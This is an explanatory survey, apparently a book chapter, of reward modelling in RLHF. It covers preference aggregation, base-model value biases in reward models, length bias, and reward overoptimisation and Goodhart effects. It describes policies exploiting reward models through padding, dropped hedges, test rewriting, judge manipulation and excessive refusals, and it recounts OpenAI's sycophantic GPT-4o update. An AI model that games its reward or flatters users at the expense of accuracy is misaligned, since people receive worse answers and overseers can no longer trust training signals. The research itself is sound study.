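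There is a good case for keeping a single score. It has worked well on tasks where labellers mostly agree, and it needs few labels per person. On factual questions, pooling labels can cancel out errors that personal reward models would preserve. A single score gives everyone the same standard, which outsiders can test and criticise. Borda count gives too little weight to students who need a grant, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous.

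These arguments support having one score, but not necessarily the one that pooled labels produce. Developers could estimate labellers' preferences separately and then combine them by a rule they have chosen and published.

### Labelling to influence the result

Under Borda count, labellers can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the first example, 55% of labellers prefer the blunt answer, A, but the tactful answer, B, wins. If those labellers still rank A first but falsely rank the rambling answer, C, above B, then B's total falls from 1.45 to 0.90 and C's rises from 0.45 to 1.00. A's total stays at 1.10, so A wins. This works if more than 35% of all labellers lie in this way.

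Contractors paid per label have little reason to misreport their preferences to influence the combined score, and one person among thousands has little effect. Organised users of a product that learns from their feedback might have a reason to do so and enough people to change the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive this incentive from voting theory and offer no evidence that labellers have acted on it.

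A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe Median-of-MLEs, a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that is close to strategyproof. It builds on the median of estimates for individual labellers, and one person can't move that median far by exaggerating.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that random dictatorship is fully strategyproof in their model, where benefits depend linearly on fixed features. The system picks one person at random and does what that person wants. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report matters only when the system picks them. Developers can reproduce the average effect with a single policy, without picking anyone at random. In the example with unequal stakes, random dictatorship would give A 60% of the time and B 40%, for an average benefit of 1.96, compared with 0.6 for always giving A and 4.0 for always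 giving B.

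## Same labels, different reward models: what the labels leave undetermined

The theorem linking reward models to the Borda count assumes unlimited labels on every pair of answers. Real datasets contain a few comparisons per prompt, but a reward model has to score anything the policy might write. Many scoring functions fit the same comparisons but score other text differently. The language model that developers start from partly determines which of these functions they get.

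In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence by comparing ten open reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Four are based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3, two families of open language models from 2024.

### Love and freedom

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. There are few enough tokens that researchers can use a reward model to score every one as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and rank them all. To compare such rankings, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). Another sorts words by five moral themes. For the main comparison,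 they scored only the listed words, using 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. In both groups, communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based ones had 3.67 and 2.33.

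The results for moral themes are harder to interpret. Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing. A reward model that rated loyalty as especially good should rank it lower as an answer to that question. Some of these differences may therefore reflect a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

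The underlying language models showed the same split between agency and communion before anyone turned them into reward models. Let $p$ be the probability that a Gemma model gives to a word as its answer, and $q$ the probability that a Llama model gives it. By the same mathematics as in direct preference optimisation, $\log q - \log p$ acts as a reward that would turn the first model into the second. Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average probability, so that tokens neither model would ever produce didn't dominate:

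$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

In a comparison of small versions of the two models, "Freedom" had the highest value of any token and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also had a higher value than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of different sizes.

### Training on identical labels

The public reward models also differed in their training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion, and used the same labels, Bradley-Terry loss and settings for both. With about 77,000 labelled pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training, narrowed over about the first third, and then stayed roughly constant.

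Training on more labels reduced the difference, but in runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, it took about 100,000 to largely remove it. That many weren't enough for a third reward model, built from Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Another developer's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That developer's method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

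These experiments trained small models and tracked the gap on a single question. They also trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory. Training the whole network might remove more of what the model started with.

The results still mean that pretraining can influence the final system through the reward model as well as through the KL penalty. If developers build the reward model and the policy from the same model family, the reward scores may favour the same tendencies that the penalty preserves. No labeller in these experiments had to choose between freedom and love, so we can't tell from the labels which ranking is wrong. Developers who pick a base model for its leaderboard position are making part of this value judgement, perhaps without noticing.

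### What one-word answers can show

The method of scoring every token comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by largely the same team. The reward models the team studied included two that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the Llama-based one to "freedom". Their lowest-scoring tokens differed even more. The Gemma-based model's were mostly slurs and words about violence, and the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of computer code.

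The 2025 paper also found that closeness on the leaderboard predicted similarity between reward models much better than a shared base model did (regression weights of 0.69 and 0.05). But the three highest-ranked reward models in the sample were all built on Gemma, and the next three on Llama. Leaderboard position is therefore partly a proxy for the base model, and ten reward models are too few to separate their effects reliably.

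Christian and colleagues compared reward models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. On average, two reward models put a pair of topics in the same order about 78% of the time. A reward model and the site's users agreed about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The users weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so some disagreement is unsurprising.

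More worryingly, the users ranked "Black people" about 200th among more than 7,000 topics, while the average rank across reward models was about 6,600th. In the one-word test, the Llama-based reward model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score of all tokens. A low score for an odd answer isn't a problem in itself, but this one was lower than the score for almost every meaningless piece of code. Christian and colleagues suspect that labellers often rejected hateful answers that mentioned these groups, so the reward model learned to penalise the mention as well as the hatred. If so, the labels were consistent both with penalising only the hatred and with penalising the mention too. The developers documented their training data too poorly for anyone to test this explanation.

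The reward model may penalize any mention of the groups without having learned to treat them as bad. In a search for the lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" appeared in the results for both the greatest thing and the worst thing, which suggests this kind of penalty. It could still do harm, for example by making a chatbot reluctant to discuss antisemitism.

When the question asked for the best thing, scores also distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only five of the ten reward models showed the reversal. Non-committal answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking labellers only which answer is better may leave reward models less sensitive to differences between bad answers. Anthropic's red-teamers instead picked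 the more harmful reply, but Christian and colleagues did not test whether that changes the resulting scores.

The scores of one-word answers are good evidence that reward models with similar leaderboard results can score the same text very differently, but weaker evidence about ordinary use. Preference data consists mostly of full answers, so a single token is an unusual input, and a policy held near its starting point would almost never reply to these questions with a fragment of code. The score of a full answer also depends on how its words fit together, so a reward model that ranks "freedom" above "love" might still score two paragraphs of marriage advice sensibly. Searches for high-scoring longer answers found some of the same patterns, but many of the results weren't grammatical. To learn how these differences affect a chatbot, researchers would need to train policies against the different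 reward models and compare what they write.

### How length enters the score

Length is a simpler case because researchers can measure it in ordinary answers. Suppose that in every labelled pair, the chosen answer is 100 words longer and contains one more correct fact than the other. At least three rules explain the labels equally well.

| Rule for the score | Gap on the labelled pairs | Gap when the extra 100 words are padding |
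|---|---|---|
| 1 point per fact | 1 | 0 |
| 1 point per 100 words | 1 | 1 |
| Half a point for each | 1 | 0.5 |

A million more pairs of this kind wouldn't distinguish the rules, whereas the gap between Gemma and Llama shrank as labels accumulated. Developers need pairs in which the longer response isn't the one with more correct facts. Without them, the network and the training method determine which rule is learned. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and length is much easier to detect than the number of correct facts.

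Real data contain some short answers that win, so the association between length and winning is weaker, but optimisation can magnify it. If the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model learns only length, the score gap is $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. Training at $\beta = 0.1$ then multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A policy that initially gave each answer half the time would now give the longer one 98% of the time. The policy can also raise its score by padding answers with words that add no facts, because the reward model scores only length.

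Singhal and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They traced the growing length of trained models' answers to the reward models, and found length bias even when researchers balanced the data. One of their remedies was to subtract a fixed penalty for length during training. Lamparth and Fein's group later reported that other researchers had tried this penalty again on three newer language models and found that answer quality still declined late in training. The remaining fault seemed to be excessive refusals, which a length penalty does not prevent.

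### Removing one bias may expose another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that we should expect such results. If a reward model relies on several features that don't improve an answer, penalising one of them leaves the policy free to exploit the others. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from each answer's score, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and did four training runs at each setting. They then gave the trained policies multiple-choice and trivia questions. For each trivia question, the policy had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

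| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
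| Right answers that became wrong after the user questioned them | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. At $\lambda = 8$ it also made the policy less accurate on trivia and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was responsible. The measure of sycophancy in the last row did not change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation moving from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, and hedges take up words, so a length penalty further rewards dropping them. This explanation is plausible, but the results only partly support it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from falling accuracy. A strong penalty might have damaged the policy's recall of facts in some other way. The researchers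 didn't measure whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the change. They tested one small policy with one reward model, and the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%.

There were other features to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit, which found that the same reward model gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words and to answers with invented quotations from named officials. Another language model, which the auditors used as a judge, scored both kinds of answer lower.

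The team also retested two published corrections for length on five reward models. The first fits a curve that predicts the score from length and subtracts the prediction. Across all prompts together, this cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For most of the reward models, the correlation also changed direction, so that shorter answers tended to score higher. When the team used the corrected scores to pick the best of 64 answers, quality rose slightly for two reward models, fell slightly for two and barely changed for one.

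The second correction removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activity. It reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models and improved the chosen answers for four, so correcting one bias can work. The researchers, some of whom had helped develop this method, didn't check whether it increased reliance on other features.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can't confirm success by testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, even if they know the true quality of each one. The outcome depends on the starting policy, because training reweights the answers that policy already gives. The same corrected scores can worsen a policy that often writes short, overconfident answers and improve one that rarely does. Developers therefore have to optimise a policy and measure what else has changed. The team surveyed 30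 published papers on correcting reward models, and none reported enough to rule out substitution.

### When longer answers are what people want

Before developers remove the effect of length on a reward model's scores, they have to decide that it is a bias. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if, among answers to the same prompt that match on every other measured feature, true quality doesn't depend on it. By that definition, whether length is spurious depends on what else developers measure. If they don't count facts, length indicates how many facts an answer contains, and removing its effect makes the scores less accurate. If they do, length may add no information about quality.

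Developers can test part of this by showing labellers two answers with the same content, one padded. If labellers pick the shorter one, the reward model is wrong by the labellers' own standards to score longer answers higher. If they pick the padded one, they may value the extra explanation, or they may be taking length as a sign of effort and would disregard it on reflection. The labels fit both accounts, as they did with the flattering answer.

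The definition also requires a measure of true quality. Lamparth and colleagues used trivia accuracy, which is reasonable for factual questions but a poor measure of the quality of an apology or a bedtime story. People also differ in what they need. A nurse reading between patients may want the dose and one warning, while a student may learn more from a second explanation. A fixed penalty per 100 tokens deducts the same amount for the extra words in both cases.

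## Optimising against a known target: how far learned rewards drift

A policy's score can keep rising after its outputs have stopped improving. To see when this happens, researchers need a judgement of the outputs that isn't used in training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people for this judgement. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, using a reward model fitted to labellers' choices between pairs of summaries.

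The method worked well with moderate optimisation. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered preference for the policies by about five points, but people still chose the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

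They then trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, they fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

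Hand-written metrics have the same problem. Stiennon and colleagues also selected summaries by ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitation models, but on only about 50% of those from the policy trained with human feedback, no better than chance. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of the comparisons from that policy.

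### A reward model in place of people

Measuring the whole curve with human judges takes a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

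They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged, samples $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n still changes the distribution of answers that users would see, and its KL divergence has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. Keeping the best of $n$ multiplies that answer's probability by $nu^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers kept gives

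$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The researchers measured distance from the starting policy by $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the average gold score after optimisation:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are positive, and their fitted values differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ describes how quickly optimisation helps, and $b$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit.

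For best-of-n, the derivative is $a - 2bd$, so the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, where it equals $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $a - b\log d - b$, so the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where it equals $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-n (not the paper's), the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples per prompt.

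| Samples per prompt, $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten samples, and the decline after the peak is slow. The gold score wouldn't return to zero until $d = 5$, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning can go much further from the starting policy, because each update builds on the last.

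Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, before extending the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a close fit to data they had already seen. They are less confident about the formula for reinforcement learning near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. In the reinforcement-learning fits, $a$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, while $b$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. The peak depends exponentially on $b$, so even a small fall in $b$ can change it a lot. If $a = 1$ and $b$ falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from $d = 4.5$ to $d = 10.3$ and its height rises from 1.8 to 3.1.

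More labels also helped, although the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686 on the usual loss, where guessing scores 0.693. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different ones gave 0.655, so extra training steps helped very little without new labels.

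Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not over-optimise faster. It started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. They compared only two sizes, which isn't enough to establish a trend.

The result for the KL penalty is more surprising, since developers use the penalty to prevent this problem. The penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but didn't measurably raise the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result could depend on their training settings. Their algorithm also limits how far each update can move the policy, so even the runs without a penalty were partly constrained.

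KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold score, perhaps because a policy can change its wording in many ways that affect neither score. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

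### Kinds of Goodhart effect

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues relate their curves to four versions of this law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score $c$, the average gold score is

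$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the gold score and the noise have equal variances, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. The proxy overestimates the gold score here, but selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected gold score. This kind of noise therefore can't explain why the gold score eventually falls.

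*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches outputs unlike those in the labelled data. For example, a proxy that has learned to favour length may keep doing so for answers far longer than any that were labelled. The researchers think this accounts for most of the decline, and so for most of $b$. This would explain why $b$ falls as proxies get larger, if larger reward models generalise better beyond the labelled data.

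In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy rewards something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, it might reward padding because informative answers tend to be long. In these experiments, the effect would look much like noise.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when the policy manipulates the proxy. The researchers thought their 2022 models were too weak for this and warned that more capable ones might not follow the same curves. A 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, lists test rewriting and the manipulation of judge models among the patterns researchers now study. The 2022 formulas may therefore be a poor guide to how today's policies behave under strong optimisation.

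### When rare errors are very large

A small KL divergence doesn't always protect a policy from the proxy's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that whether it does depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{sx}P(X > x)$ grows without limit for every $s > 0$. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

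If the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. We can construct one by raising the total probability of all outputs with a reward above some high threshold $t$ to $c/t$. These outputs then add at least $c$ to the average reward, however high the threshold is. The table uses $c = 10$. The probability of a reward above $x$ is $x^{-3}$ in the heavy-tailed example and $e^{-x}$ in the light-tailed one.

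| Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above it after the change | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average reward rises by about 15 in every heavy-tailed case and by 10 in every light-tailed one. With a heavy tail, the KL divergence from the starting policy falls almost to zero as the policy concentrates on rarer and more extreme outputs. If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality isn't, these policies can have a very high proxy reward while their average quality is no better than the starting policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

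The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. The authors think training with the usual penalty would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value, as some developers do. Capping rewards rules out the problem but may create another. For example, an investment system with capped rewards has no incentive to keep a very large loss from growing.

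They also prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes average quality grow without limit, so over-optimisation never sets in. Independence is the doubtful assumption. Suppose the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large errors about mediocre ones, too high as often as too low. The highest scores then belong mostly to mediocre answers that the proxy overrates, so extreme selection brings average quality back to where it started.

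Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, although one from random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the starting policy and would raise average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for so large a divergence. But they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

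If reward models are light-tailed, the declines in the 2022 experiments need another explanation. The authors think the errors probably weren't independent of quality, because whatever earns an undeserved score, such as padding, may also make an answer worse. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct preference optimisation is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using direct preference optimisation and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. For each combination they tried seven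 values of $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. GPT-4 then judged how often the resulting summaries beat those in the dataset.

For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. With a weak KL penalty, most runs did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these curves well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ did about equally well, so the result is weak evidence for that formula.

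Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that the labels don't determine how much probability a policy should give to unlabelled answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one label for A over B and one for B over A. If the starting policy gave A and B equally often, the loss is lowest for any policy that still does, including one that gives A and B 1% of the time each and C, which nobody labelled, 98% of the time. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

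They also tested a correction for length, which changed how the win rate depended on KL divergence. Summaries still got worse with too much optimisation, and the correction may have aggravated this. Developers could not have spotted the decline from ordinary training statistics, because how accurately a policy's implied reward predicted the labels had little or no relation to its win rate, except that larger models did better on both.

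### Tests from 2026

The 2022 experiments didn't yield a clear rule for how many labels a given amount of optimisation requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one in a paper revised in September. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the limit on KL divergence, the achievable improvement in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

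The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. A policy with a KL limit of $K$ can be about as selective as picking the best of $e^K$ answers. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the rest, so being more selective than picking the best of $2M$ achieves nothing. The KL limit should therefore grow as $\log M$.

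This implies steeply diminishing returns. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable improvement by about 40%, and doubling to 600,000 adds less than 3%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score over a range of best-of-n settings. With noise-free labels and the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth much more clearly than the square root. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted slightly better than $\log M$. When noise changed about a third of the labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fitted about equally well.

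However, the datasets grew by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, from 2 prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The improvement may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of labels. The formula also describes what the best use of the labels could achieve, so it never decreases in $K$ and predicts a plateau where ordinary proxies can produce a decline. The authors didn't train any policies or collect any human labels.

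A model can also miss the intended target when developers add several rewards together, even if each reward is accurate. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied language models that received one reward for a correct answer and another for a desirable extra such as brevity. Programmed rules supplied both rewards, so human labelling errors played no part. One task was to find the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. A model trained only on correctness took 205 tokens to reach the right answer, 4, while a model trained on the sum of both rewards used 8 tokens and wrongly answered 1.

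Suppose a short guess always earns one point for brevity, while careful work earns one point for correctness 80% of the time but is too long to earn the brevity point. The guess earns 1 on average and careful work earns 0.8, so training favours guessing. If developers cut the brevity reward to 0.5, careful work earns more in this example, but guessing still earns more on problems that the model solves less than half the time. This fits the finding that a weight that was safe for a model of one size failed at another size.

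Their remedy is to give the extra reward only when the main one is earned. For one 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of problems solved within four attempts from 22.0% to 58.1%. The procedure picks the main reward automatically, by training on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes the policy least. In mathematics it picked correctness, and few people would object. If the rewards were helpfulness and harmlessness, deciding which should come first would be a value judgement, and measuring how much each changes the policy wouldn't settle it.

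### How well the remedies work

Early stopping has the most direct support. Past a certain point, more optimisation made outputs worse in the summarisation study (judged by people), the 2022 experiments (judged by the gold model) and the tests of direct methods (judged by GPT-4). That point is hard to find in a real project because the proxy score keeps rising past it, so developers need people, or another judge they trust, to evaluate several versions of the policy during training. They may be able to save money by finding the point with a small policy, if its position doesn't depend on policy size. Quality may also start to fall for some users while it is still rising for most, which an average score would not show.

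KL penalties are less effective than their popularity suggests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty was no better than stopping early, and the heavy-tail theorem shows that a small KL divergence isn't sufficient in the worst case. Some researchers have proposed limiting changes in the situations a policy reaches instead of changes in its individual actions. Kwa and colleagues say their result also applies to this version if it uses KL divergence. Developers who combine several rewards can instead constrain some of them, but Li and colleagues report that correctness deteriorated severely under such methods too.

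Fresh labels address the cause of extremal Goodhart, because people judge the kind of outputs that the policy has started to produce. The clearest example so far is the Pong policy from 2017, which learned to rally endlessly after people stopped labelling early. Gao and colleagues calculated how much fresh labels could help. Suppose developers cover a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. If the stages add up and $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the final gold score is

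$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 0.4$ and $d = 10$, a single stage gives 0.8 and four stages give 6.3. These values are calculated, not measured, and the formula can't hold for very large $k$, since it would imply unlimited improvement. Fresh labels also don't reduce regressional Goodhart or correct mistakes that labellers make every time. Wang and colleagues suggest, as part of a hypothesis they don't test, that repeated rounds may even lead the policy and the reward model to converge on shared blind spots.

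Developers can also train an ensemble, a set of reward models that all score each answer, and trust a high score only if most or all of them agree. This is most useful against chance errors in training. If five reward models each had an independent 10% chance of overrating a bad answer, all five would do so only once in 100,000 cases. Ensembles are least useful against faults in the labelling scheme. If the labels favoured long answers, all five models would probably learn to overrate them. Li and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues which found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models without eliminating it, because the members share systematic errors.

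### What counts as gold

All the gold scores from 2022 come from a model that OpenAI trained on the labels for InstructGPT. The curves measure how far a policy departs from what that gold model scores highly, so they can't show whether the labelling scheme behind it was right. If the gold model scores confident mistakes too highly, a proxy with the same fault looks accurate, and a policy that makes more of these mistakes appears to improve.

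In one of the printed examples, the prompt is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", the usual solution, and the gold model gave it 0.48. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability" that lets in water and damages passing vehicles, and the gold model gave it 0.55. The extra optimisation therefore improved the answer by the gold model's score, though most people would say it made the answer worse. One riddle is little evidence about averages, but a curve of gold scores would not reveal this kind of mistake, because the error is in the gold scores themselves.

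Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their example of the further gap between what labellers choose and what they want is the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. Labelling schemes can also differ from each other, as OpenAI's did when it changed its contractors' priorities between training and evaluation. Researchers could train a gold model on each set of priorities and would presumably find a peak in both curves, but they couldn't use the curves to decide which priorities to adopt.

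Using people as judges, as in the summarisation study, removes the need for a gold model, but the judges still need a standard for what counts as good. Stiennon and colleagues used their own judgement of what makes a good summary and trained their labellers to agree with them. They considered this reasonable because it is fairly clear what makes a summary good. Where people disagree about how a model should behave, they thought researchers' labels were probably the wrong gold standard, and that developers should hire labellers from the groups the technology affects.

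## ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal: how a preference for agreement grows

A product's users are an obvious source of labels because they know what they wanted and are affected by the answers. ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as a reward in training an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

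### The April 2025 update

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains such updates with several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and more recent data.

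Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". Neither account gives the weights or compares versions trained with and without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from that data.

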